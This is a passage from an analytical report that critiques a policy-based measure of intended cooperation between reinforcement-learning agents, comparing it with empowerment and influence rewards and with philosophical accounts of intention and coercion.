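The football experiment used TiZero, a strong existing model in which all players on a team share one policy. The policy receives each player's number as an input, so players can take different roles.

Here, Selmonaj and colleagues always processed the opponents first, then the teammates, and finally the player with the ball or the striker, moving each group as a unit, instead of averaging over orders. The scores therefore measure how the opponents and the teammates, each as a group, affected one player, and don't divide credit among individuals. Instead of consensus, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far that player's policy shifted from one sub-step to the next. They treat such a shift as a sign that the player has changed its strategy.

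They looked at one match in detail and picked out three episodes:

- When the team lost the ball and won it back near the penalty area, uncertainty increased and strategies shifted.
- When the opponents scored, value dropped and there was a large change of strategy.
- Just before the ball player scored, the opponents were reducing both its expected reward and its certainty, while its teammates were making it more decided about shooting.

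The last of these best illustrates what the method might be good for. Here the method separates the effects of two groups on the same player within a few moments of play, and it identifies a scene that a person can then reconstruct and check. But Selmonaj and colleagues chose the three episodes themselves while looking at the value scores. They don't say how often similar jumps in certainty or strategy occurred when nothing of interest was happening. They also say that the scores based on policies "do not strictly match" the value scores in this game.

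Selmonaj and colleagues averaged scores over 50 matches, calculating them every five steps, or 600 times a match. They looked at the effects on three attackers (the right midfielder, the center forward and the left midfielder) and separately on whoever had the ball. For the three attackers, changes in certainty again accompanied changes in value. Opponents made the right midfielder less certain and teammates made the left midfielder more certain, which the researchers take as a hint of slight insecurity on the right side.

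Neither opponents nor teammates had a noticeable average effect on the ball player's value or certainty, though its policy changed a great deal. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that the ball player copes well with disturbances by adapting its strategy often. The figures fit another explanation equally well. Large positive and negative changes in certainty can cancel out in the average, but the change in policy is measured as a divergence, which is never negative, so its average stays high whenever the policy keeps changing. In the match they studied closely, opponents and teammates visibly affected the ball player just before a goal, and the averages don't show these effects.

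### How strong is the evidence?

Selmonaj and colleagues rely on plots and describe the correspondence between certainty and value with words such as "reasonable". They report no correlation coefficient or significance test. They had both scores for the same moves in the same games, so they could have calculated how closely the two agreed. They would have needed to do this separately for teammates and opponents, because a single number for Tag would mix cases in which certainty and value rise together with cases in which they diverge.

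The value scores aren't a perfect standard either. Selmonaj and colleagues support them by citing a proof by Beechey and colleagues that Shapley values can correctly attribute a value function's predictions to features of the situation. But that proof concerns a single agent and compares subsets of features, while the ICV compares complete situations before and after a move, as Selmonaj and colleagues point out. Agreement with the value version shows that a policy-based score tracks the critic's estimates, but not that those estimates are right for situations in the middle of a time step.

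Drawing only one random order per time step adds further uncertainty. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) shows how researchers can check this kind of shortcut. Its method estimates how much each type of input contributes to a robot's behavior in each phase of a task. The true contributions can't be observed while the robot is working, so the researchers built a game small enough to compute all the Shapley values exactly. They compared these values with estimates from 2 to 512 random orders, repeating each condition 64 times. The tests covered contributions that were independent, that had a delayed effect, and that depended on one another. With 128 orders, the average error was below 0.03. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, also rose as the researchers drew more orders.

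The same check would be easy for the foraging game, because only four orders count for each of the three agents. Selmonaj and colleagues plot the sampled scores without comparing them with the exact ones. The sampling error is probably small with 500 episodes.

A case where the right answer is known would also help. Heuillet and colleagues had one in their harvesting game, where one agent visibly contributed nothing. In the foraging task here, every agent is indispensable, so there is no idle agent to check the ICV against. Testing whether the ICV measures intention would take more than an idle agent. One could train some agents to want their teammates to succeed and others to care only about their own reward, then put both kinds in situations where they have the same effect on a teammate. The ICV would almost certainly be the same for both, since peakedness takes no account of the mover's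 goals.

Selmonaj and colleagues name three limitations of their method. It needs considerable computation in large environments, because a program has to split up each time step and reconstruct the situations in between. The scores are less accurate when agents can't see the whole state. Averaging over many contributions, which all Shapley methods do, can also make the results less accurate, even when every agent sees the whole state.

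### Is a gain in certainty the same as mutual information?

Apart from the experiments, Selmonaj and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for peakedness. Their Proposition 2 states that the gain in a waiting agent's certainty equals the mutual information between the mover's action and the waiting agent's next action. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another. For the actions of agents $i$ and $j$ it is

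$$I(A^i; A^j) = H(A^j) - \sum_a p(a)\, H(A^j \mid A^i = a).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that agent $i$ chooses action $a$, and $H(A^j)$ is the entropy of agent $j$'s action when agent $i$'s action is unknown.

This is an established way of measuring influence. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) calculates it between one agent's action and another's at the next time step, and treats a high value as a sign of influence and a low one as a sign of independent action. The calculation needs the probability of every pair of actions, which the researchers estimate from many samples of play. The measure works even though their agents have deterministic policies, for which peakedness would never change.

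The gain in certainty can be negative, so it can't always equal the mutual information, which is never negative. Suppose P2 is going left with probability 0.9, at an entropy of 0.63 bits, and a move by P1 leaves P2 choosing evenly among four moves, at 2 bits. The gain is 0.63 − 2 = −1.37 bits. The experiments also include negative scores, for example where football opponents made the right midfielder less certain. These scores could not occur if Proposition 2 held as stated.

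The problem arises because the ICV uses only the action P1 took, while mutual information averages over every action P1 might have taken. An action that confuses P2 can lower that average without making it negative.

The proof also relies on an approximation. Mutual information depends on how P2 would act in the old situation if it knew P1's action, but P2's policy can't provide this because its only input is the situation. Selmonaj and colleagues assume that P2 would act about as it does in the new situation, after P1's action has taken effect. They assume this because the agents would otherwise need policies that allow for communication. The assumption is reasonable for the key, because P2 has much the same reason to go left whether it learns that P1 is stepping on the key or sees the lock open.

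Even with this approximation, the ICV averaged over P1's actions need not equal the mutual information. In the formula for mutual information, $H(A^j)$ is the entropy of P2's average policy after P1 moves, with each possible action by P1 weighted by its probability. The ICV instead uses P2's policy before P1 moves, and the method does not guarantee that this policy equals the average.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that P1 opens the lock with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it closed. With the lock open, P2 goes left with probability 0.9. With the lock closed, it goes down with probability 0.9. Its other moves share the remaining probability equally in both cases, so its entropy after P1's move is 0.63 bits either way. The average of these two policies has an entropy of 1.35 bits, and the mutual information is 1.35 − 0.63, or about 0.73 bits before rounding. P1's average credit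 depends on where P2 started:

| P2's policy before P1 moves | Entropy before | P1's average credit | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly the average of the two later policies | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| the undecided policy used earlier | 1.69 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| already going down with probability 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.73 |

In the last row, P1 determines whether P2 will probably go left or down, but gets no credit for it. If one of P1's moves left P2's policy unchanged and the other made it uniform, the average credit would be −0.69 bits, while the mutual information would be about 0.34 bits.

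Credit can also exceed mutual information, as it does for a reliable helper. If P1 always steps on the key, its action is known in advance, so the mutual information is 0. P1 would still receive 1.06 bits of credit for its effect on an undecided P2.

This undermines the link to empowerment, the greatest influence an agent could have on its own future situation. Selmonaj and colleagues define *instrumental empowerment* as the greatest mutual information that the mover could produce, under any policy, between its action and a waiting agent's next action. They say the gain in certainty equals this maximum if the mover's policy achieves it. In the example with the lock, the maximum is 0.73 bits, and P1 reaches it by opening the lock exactly half the time. An agent trained to win would have no reason to do that and would instead open the lock whenever this helped.

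The scores in the three experiments don't depend on Proposition 2, because Selmonaj and colleagues computed them from the difference in entropy. That difference is still a usable measure of whether a move made a teammate more or less sure of what to do. Its sign also distinguishes a move that guides a teammate from one that confuses it, which mutual information doesn't do. Computing the mutual information would require replaying the moves P1 could have made but didn't, and weighting each by its probability.

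## Is changing another agent's options the same as helping it?

When P1 opens the lock, P2 gains a route and becomes surer which route to take. Selmonaj and colleagues credit P1 for the gain in certainty. In most earlier attempts to recognize help without knowing anyone's goals, researchers measured the added options instead, assuming that an agent is better off the more it can do.

### Empowerment

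In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) made this assumption precise. They wanted one quantity that could guide any organism or robot, without anyone having to design a separate goal for each task. In their view, sugar gives a bacterium more possibilities for action, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. They also mention the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

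Simply counting moves isn't enough, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat an agent's actions as signals that travel through the environment to the agent's own sensors. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the largest amount of information that can get through:

$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $S_{t+n}$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I$ is mutual information. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing among the sequences, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wants or usually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – An Introduction*, describe empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. Random disturbances lower empowerment, and effects that the agent can't sense don't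 count.

For example, an agent on a grid might be able to stay put or step into one of four neighboring cells. On open ground, if it can tell the five resulting positions apart, its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. In a dead end with walls on three sides, four of the five actions leave it where it is, so only two results are possible and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it can't sense its position, its empowerment is 0.

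The formula does not require the control to be useful. Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash it can see. If evolution favored empowerment, the creature would keep both its eyes and its flash, even if the flash were useless.

### Rewarding influence on others

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carried the idea over to groups. They gave agents an additional reward for affecting what other agents did. At each step, agent $k$ works out how agent $j$ would have been likely to act if $k$ had chosen differently. Averaging these policies, weighted by how likely $k$ was to choose each action, gives $j$'s policy as it would be if $j$ ignored $k$. The reward is the distance between that average and $j$'s policy given what $k$ actually did:

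$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\big\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\big]$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The reward averaged over $k$'s actions equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

They tested the reward on groups of five agents in two games where selfish play benefits an agent in the short run. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

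| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 89 | 485 |
| Rewarded for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Rewarded for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Rewarded for influence, using their own predictions of others | 392 | 588 |

These figures come from the best settings Jaques and colleagues found in a search, with five training runs each. For Harvest, they left out runs in which an agent never learned to pick apples, because this leaves more apples for the others, which raises the total.

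Recordings of the games suggest how influence led to cooperation. In Cleanup, one agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was chasing an apple, so a neighbor that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movement that one had appeared. In a simpler test, one agent was trapped in a box and a second could open the box or eat apples. When the second agent had the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of trials, while an ordinary agent never did.

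Freeing a prisoner is helpful, but it also happens to be the action that changes the prisoner's behavior most. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others uncooperatively, and the lock example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose, as before, that P2 goes left with probability 0.9 if the lock is open and down with probability 0.9 if it is closed. If P1 opens the lock half the time, it earns 0.73 bits for either choice. If P1 opens it nine times in ten, opening it earns only 0.07 bits, while leaving it closed earns 2.46 because that choice is less expected. Only the game's ordinary reward gives P1 a reason to prefer opening the lock.

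Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages is safer, since a listener trained on its own reward can ignore messages that don't help it. Across 100 training conditions, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They caution that this may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, so that a speaker that misleads others loses its influence. The argument also doesn't extend to physical changes, because P2 can ignore a bad message from P1 but not a closed exit.

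*Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (2022) describes a related method that measures the potential influence between agents' actions. The method is meant to stop agents from relying on the habits of the partners they trained with, and it improved performance in three simulated cooperation tasks. Responsiveness helps agents coordinate, but a partner can also exploit it.

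### Widening another agent's choices

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained a helper for an agent whose goals it didn't know. Their reasoning was that some things, such as staying alive and having resources, are useful for almost any goal. They took the ability to reach many future situations as the most general of these, and rewarded the helper for increasing the choice of the other agent, the leader. They proposed three ways to measure choice:

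- Discrete choice is the number of situations the leader can reach within $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's situation $n$ steps later, given its policy.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's policy for its next action.

They preferred these measures to empowerment because a helper can estimate them by watching the other agent. To calculate that agent's empowerment, the helper would need a list of the agent's possible actions and a simulator of the environment.

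In the first experiment, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this if it looked many steps ahead and gave enough weight to the leader's later choices. In a second layout, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. A far-sighted helper kept out of the way. A helper that looked only a few steps ahead, but still gave weight to the later ones, stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. A dead end offers few choices, so keeping the leader away from its apple increased the leader's measured choice.

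Franzmeyer and colleagues ran larger tests in versions of the foraging and Tag games that Selmonaj and colleagues later used to study ICVs. The helper's reward was the leader's immediate choice, calculated directly from the leader's policy. In the foraging game, the leader earned about as much as it did with a helper that shared its reward. In Tag, three helpers rewarded this way protected a leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the constant feedback made learning easier, since the shared reward arrived only when a pursuer caught the leader.

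Immediate choice is the entropy $H$, and peakedness is the maximum entropy minus $H$, so anything that increases one decreases the other by the same amount. Yet researchers found support for both measures in the foraging game. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiment, a leader with a cooperative partner had an average entropy of 55.3% of the maximum and earned 94.3% of the possible reward. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 19.1% and 4.0%. Selmonaj and colleagues, however, found that entropy falls as expected reward rises.

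The two findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Selmonaj and colleagues follow agents through an episode as they converge on an apple and have nothing left to decide. Franzmeyer and colleagues compare whole episodes with good and bad partners, and report that entropy is low when the leader has to wait for a partner and high when it could approach several apples. A leader with a useless partner probably spends much of its time beside an apple, quite certain of what to do but earning nothing. Entropy can therefore be low whether or not a partner has helped.

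### The four cases under both signs

The key-and-lock game illustrates the conflict. To calculate P2's empowerment, suppose that P2 can also stand still but never does, which leaves the earlier entropies unchanged. While the lock is closed, P2 could be in any of four cells after one step: its own, or the one above, below or to the right. Its empowerment is therefore 2 bits. Opening the lock adds a fifth cell and raises its empowerment to 2.32 bits. In the blocking case, P2 can only stay in its cell or leave by one exit, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

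| Case | Change in P2's empowerment | Change in P2's immediate choice | P1's credit by peakedness | P2's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | +0.32 | −1.06 | +1.06 | 0.4 → 0.9 |
| On the way | +0.32 | −1.06 | +1.06 | 0.4 → 0.9 |
| Late | +0.32 | −1.06 | +1.06 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Blocking | −1.00 | −1.06 | +1.06 | 0.4 → 0.2 |

Peakedness doesn't distinguish blocking P2 from helping it, because P2's policy becomes equally concentrated in all four cases. Changing the sign of the measure therefore can't fix the problem. Immediate choice wrongly counts opening the lock as a loss for P2.

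Empowerment does distinguish opening the lock from closing the exits. It concerns P2's options, whereas immediate choice concerns what P2 is likely to do with them. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that empowerment equals entropic choice if the maximum is replaced with the leader's own policy and actions have deterministic results. That replacement makes the measure much easier to estimate but loses the distinction between options and policy.

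But empowerment gets the blocking case right only because the routes in this game happen to be useful to P2. If the key opened a dead end on P2's left instead of the path to the target, P2's one-step empowerment would still rise by 0.32 bits. If P1 walled off several dead ends, P2's empowerment would fall even though P1 had saved P2 from a wrong turn. Measuring empowerment over more steps would account for a dead end leading to fewer places, but not for which place P2 is trying to reach, so a target at the end of a narrow passage would still score low.

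### Why counting options fails as a measure of freedom

Economists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice itself, leaving aside whether it makes people better off. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions that look harmless:

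- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Together, these conditions allow only one ranking, by the number of options. By the first condition, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. Adding c to both shows that {a, c} and {b, c} do too, and similar steps show that all pairs are equal. The second condition puts every pair above every single option. Repeating the argument for larger sets shows that the set with more options offers more freedom, whatever the options are.

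Pattanaik and Xu did not consider this a satisfactory measure of freedom, and they saw a problem with the third condition. Adding a red car gives a real alternative to someone who can travel only by train, but very little to someone who already has a blue car. The condition treats the two additions alike.

Amartya Sen objected to measuring a person's freedom by counting her options. By that measure, three options that she considers terrible give her as much freedom as three that she considers excellent. Sen argued that we can't judge how much freedom a set of options gives someone without considering which of them she has reason to value.

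Counting options can reasonably be defended as a measure of freedom, because freedom is different from welfare and a person with many bad options is free but unlucky. But it doesn't measure help. P2 needs a route to the target, and three additional routes that don't lead there don't make up for losing it. Weighting P2's options by their worth would fix the problem, but it requires knowing what P2 wants, which these methods were supposed to avoid.

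### When help for one agent costs another

A helper that knows what its user wants may still do harm, because it can widen the user's options by narrowing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three simulated agents on a 5×5 grid: a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and the bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes block their way. One version of the assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and act on it. Neither was trained to consider the bystander.

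The researchers measured the bystander's *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information between its actions and its situation three steps later under the agents' actual policies. They added this up over each episode, discounting later steps, and counted an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the total was lower than with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

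| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 96% figure is the clearest result. The assistant that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever the bystander came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that maximized empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move randomly, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

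The figures near 50% are harder to interpret because any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, meets the definition. If the rates apply that definition directly, an assistant with no systematic effect would reach about 50% through sampling error alone.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less. They weighted the two people equally for convenience, and they note that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

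In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner, and Yang and colleagues call this disempowerment by omission. It counts as disempowerment because the comparison is with an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander. The bystander is no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing.

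### Threats and offers

Robert Nozick faced the same problem of choosing a comparison in *Coercion* (1969), an analysis of what it means to force someone to act by threatening them. Threats and offers both attach a consequence to a person's choice, and both can make it obvious to her what to do. According to Nozick, a threat makes the consequences of her action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer makes them better.

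Counting an agent's options doesn't show whether someone has helped it. Before a robber appears, a traveler can keep her money or give it away, and she lives either way. Once the robber demands her money or her life, she can hand over the money and live, or keep it and die. She has two options both before and after, but the robber has taken away the one she wanted, which was to keep her money and live. Someone who offers to buy her horse leaves her existing options in place and adds another.

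Peakedness also doesn't measure whether one agent helped another. Suppose P1 could either threaten P2 or make it an offer, and either one would move P2 from its undecided policy to choosing one route with probability 0.9. P1 would get 1.06 bits of credit in both cases.

The expected course of events can mean what will probably happen or what ought to happen. Nozick discusses a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick says that when the two differ, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

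The case of the trapped bystander is similar. If people who share a room with an assistant can reasonably expect it to move boxes out of their way, then leaving the box is a failure to help them. Otherwise, the assistant has merely attended to its own user. More simulations can show what follows from each expectation, but they can't settle which one is reasonable.

### Help that the recipient doesn't notice

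In the cases so far, the recipient's policy has responded to the change in its situation. But an agent can gain an option without noticing and carry on as before. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this kind of help a hidden gift. One of their examples is a neighbor who leaves a parking space free. You benefit even if you never learn that the neighbor could have taken it.

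In a small game built around this idea, two agents each have a door to unlock, but there is only one key. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both receive another 1 once both doors are open. The agent that uses the key first must then drop it so that the other can find it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, and an agent that picks up the key gets no signal of whether the other has already used it.

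With all nine learning methods that Malenfant and Richards tried, trained agents opened both doors less often than agents moving at random, even though the game looks easy. Several of these methods were designed to assign credit within teams. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When each agent was shown its own previous action, agents trained by a basic method called policy gradient learned to share the key far more often than chance, though their success varied a great deal. The more specialized methods in that test still failed. Correcting the learning rule to account for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's changing policy made success more consistent.

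Malenfant and Richards studied how agents learn and didn't test ICVs, but we can work out what a measure based on policies would register in their game. Suppose agent 1 drops the key where agent 2 can't see it. Agent 2's policy depends on what it sees and remembers, neither of which has changed, so agent 1's credit by peakedness is 0. Some steps later, agent 2 walks up to the key and its policy changes sharply. That change follows agent 2's own move, and an ICV never gives an agent credit for making itself more certain. So agent 1 gets no credit at either point for dropping the key, even if doing so leads to the shared reward.

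Measures that don't rely on the recipient's present policy can do better. Agent 2's empowerment rises as soon as the key is on the ground, provided that the calculation covers enough steps for agent 2 to fetch the key and see its door open. A value function could also reflect the gift if it took the whole situation as input, but training one requires rewards. In the experiment, the useful information was the giver's record of what it had done. An ICV uses the recipient's reaction as evidence of cooperation, but the recipient of a hidden gift doesn't react when the giver acts.

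## What makes an effect intended and not merely foreseen or accidental?

An ICV depends on how P2's policy responds to P1's move. Philosophers who study intention look instead at the agent that moved, and ask which of its effects it was trying to bring about. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a standard example. A man works a pump handle to fill a house's water tank, and someone has poisoned the water. With one movement he is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the tank and poisoning the people who live there. Which of these does he intend to do?

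### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Suppose a man says that he is pumping water to fill a tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. Each answer describes the same action more broadly and gives the intention behind the action as previously described. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on her book, notes that these answers reverse the order of the man's reasoning, which runs from the end to the means.

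If the man replies that he didn't know he was poisoning anyone, the question doesn't apply to the poisoning. If he says he is pumping for no particular reason, the question still applies to the pumping, so he can pump intentionally without any further aim. The case is harder if he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this kind of answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional.

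She doesn't just take the agent's word for it, though. Someone can't do one thing in order to make another happen while accepting that the other won't happen. This gives a way to check P1's intention in the late case. If P1 learns that P2 has already chosen another way and still makes the detour, it isn't doing so to let P2 through.

Anscombe ascribes intentions to animals, so her approach could also apply to a trained policy that can't answer questions, even though O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls it "strikingly social". An observer can ask why a cat is crouching and, seeing its eyes fixed on a bird, answer that it is stalking the bird. In the same way, an observer could say that P1 left its route to open the lock, or that it stepped on the key because the key was in its way.

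Anscombe also argues that when we call an action intentional, we aren't describing an extra feature it has at the time. If she is right, measuring P1's step more precisely won't reveal the intention, which depends on how the step fits with what P1 knows and does before and afterwards.

### Direct and oblique intention

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham (1789) classified effects by their part in a person's motives. An effect is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of producing it did not help cause the act. A directly intentional effect is *ultimately* intentional if the person would have acted for it alone, and only *mediately* intentional if the person wanted it for what it would lead to.

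Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. The last column of the table applies Bentham's classes to P2 getting through the lock.

| Bentham's class | Tyrrel and the king | P1 and P2's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Tyrrel never thought the king was in danger | P1 doesn't know what the key does |
| Obliquely intentional | He aimed at the stag, seeing that he might well hit the king | P1 takes its shortest route, knowing that this lets P2 through |
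| Directly but mediately intentional | He killed the king to rob him | P1 lets P2 through to earn the shared reward |
| Directly and ultimately intentional | He killed the king out of hatred | P1 wants P2 to get through for its own sake |

This report counts only directly intentional effects as intended. The third row shows that an agent can intend to help without being unselfish. Criminal law treats means the same way. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. An English court found he had intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. The law can also hold people responsible for oblique intention. Ashton's example is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing the passengers will almost certainly die.

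Bentham also recognized that the prospects of two effects can influence a person at once. In the on-the-way case, if P1 walked around the key, it would lose 1 through the longer walk and another 5 in expected reward because the lock would stay closed. A P1 that has learned this has two reasons to step on the key, and either would be enough. If the lock were going to open anyway, P1 would still step on the key to save the walk, so the intention test doesn't show that P1 intended to open the lock, even though the prospect of opening it may have been one of its motives. The test can therefore show that an effect was intended, but it can't rule out intention when the agent had another sufficient reason for the same action.

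### Plans and the two bombers

The difference between intended effects and side effects matters in ethics largely because of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a standard illustration in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrorize the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will kill the children in the school next door. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman says he is interested mainly in the psychology behind the distinction, not in the moral principle.

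Bratman regards intentions as parts of plans. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) he argues that people settle on plans in advance so that they can coordinate their actions over time and with one another. His 1987 book gives intention three roles, which Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, sets out with Bratman's examples:

- An intention poses a problem of means. Terror Bomber must work out what time of day to attack and which bombs to use to kill the children.
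- It rules out conflicting plans. Terror Bomber can't also order a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the children.
- It guides action towards success. If Terror Bomber learns in midair that the children have moved to another school, he will try to follow them.

None of this is true of Strategic Bomber's attitude to the children's deaths. He doesn't have to work out how to kill them, he can adopt plans that would spare them, and if the children move, he won't follow them.

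In the detour case, a P1 that plans to open the lock has to find a way to the key, preferably before P2 chooses a route, and reject routes that miss it. If the key moves, P1 follows it, and if the first step doesn't open the lock, P1 tries again. A P1 that merely passes over the key on its shortest route does none of these things for the sake of the lock, and would skip the key if a shorter route that missed it appeared.

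But a well-trained P1 should follow a key that moves off its route, because with the payoffs used here a detour lowers its payoff by 1 and an open lock raises it by 5. P1 then resembles a Strategic Bomber who would also benefit from the children's deaths. It is difficult to tell from P1's behavior whether it intended to open the lock all along or formed a new plan when the key moved.

Bratman similarly notes that Strategic Bomber might have been just as willing to bomb the school if that had been his only option. Di Nucci takes this as an objection to double effect, because it is hard to see why the two bombers deserve different moral judgements if either would have done what the other did. For credit, this means that an agent's intention in one action may not match its general readiness to help. P1 might make a detour whenever P2 needed one, even if it stepped on this key only because the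 key was in its way.

Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* (2023) raises a problem for the claim that people don't intend known side effects. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly carries on. His attitude to the deaths plays none of Bratman's three roles. Yet he considered the deaths seriously and chose a course that included them, so he seems to have decided to kill the family. If deciding to do something means forming an intention to do it, he intended to kill them.

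Bratman and Rozeboom, in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, reject the last step and hold that a person can decide on a whole course of action without intending every part of it. Peet's solution is that we intend one thing *rather than* another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. By the same reasoning, a P1 that cares only about its own walk intends to open the lock rather than go around the key, but it doesn't intend to open the lock rather than leave P2's path closed. On Peet's view, intention depends on which alternative is used for comparison, as influence does.

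### How finely can an intention be divided?

Terror Bomber might claim that he doesn't intend the children's deaths either. Jonathan Bennett, a critic of double effect, observed that such a bomber only needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that his victims are dead. If they could come back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well. The closeness problem is that almost any harm becomes a side effect if we describe the agent's aim narrowly enough.

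Delaney's *The Doctrine of Double Effect* introduces the problem with Catholic teaching, which permits surgeons to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus and counts the fetus's death as a side effect. The same tradition forbade doctors to crush the skull of a fetus stuck during birth, even to save the mother. But a doctor could claim to intend only to narrow the skull, which would make that death a side effect too.

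FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, discusses two main replies. One, suggested by Anscombe and Philippa Foot, is that some effects are too close to the intended means for an agent to aim at one without the other. Foot imagined explorers who escape from a cave by blowing up a man stuck in its mouth. They can't seriously say that they meant to blow him to pieces but not to kill him. It is hard to say what counts as too close. Being certain to accompany the intended means can't be enough, because Strategic Bomber can't destroy the plant without killing the children.

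In his reply, Warren Quinn avoids this difficulty by asking whether the agent intended to involve the victims as a means, while foreseeing that this would harm them, rather than whether the agent intended the harm itself. Terror Bomber's plan requires the children to be hit, whereas Strategic Bomber's plan would work equally well if the school were empty. We can therefore tell the two apart without deciding whether Terror Bomber strictly intends death or only its appearance.

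An agent might get credit for helping too easily. Opening the lock and making the path passable are probably too close to separate, but P2's passage is separate from both, since in the late case the lock opens and P2 doesn't go through. Suppose the designers had given P1 a small bonus for every lock it opened. P1 would then open this one even if P2 were not in the game, so it would intend to open the lock but not to let P2 through.

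Peakedness measures the increase in P2's certainty, which even a helpful P1 may not intend. P1 needs P2 to take the open path, but it would do just as well if P2 first wavered among all its moves. In that case, P1 gets 1.06 bits of credit for a side effect of its help.

Quinn was concerned with harm, but his idea also applies to help, up to a point. If P1 makes a detour so that P2 can use the path, P1's plan involves P2, which it doesn't if P1 is only collecting bonuses. But P1's plan also involves P2 if P1 closes P2's exits to force it down one route. To tell whether P1 is helping, we still need to know what P2 gains or loses.

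### What cooperation requires beyond helping

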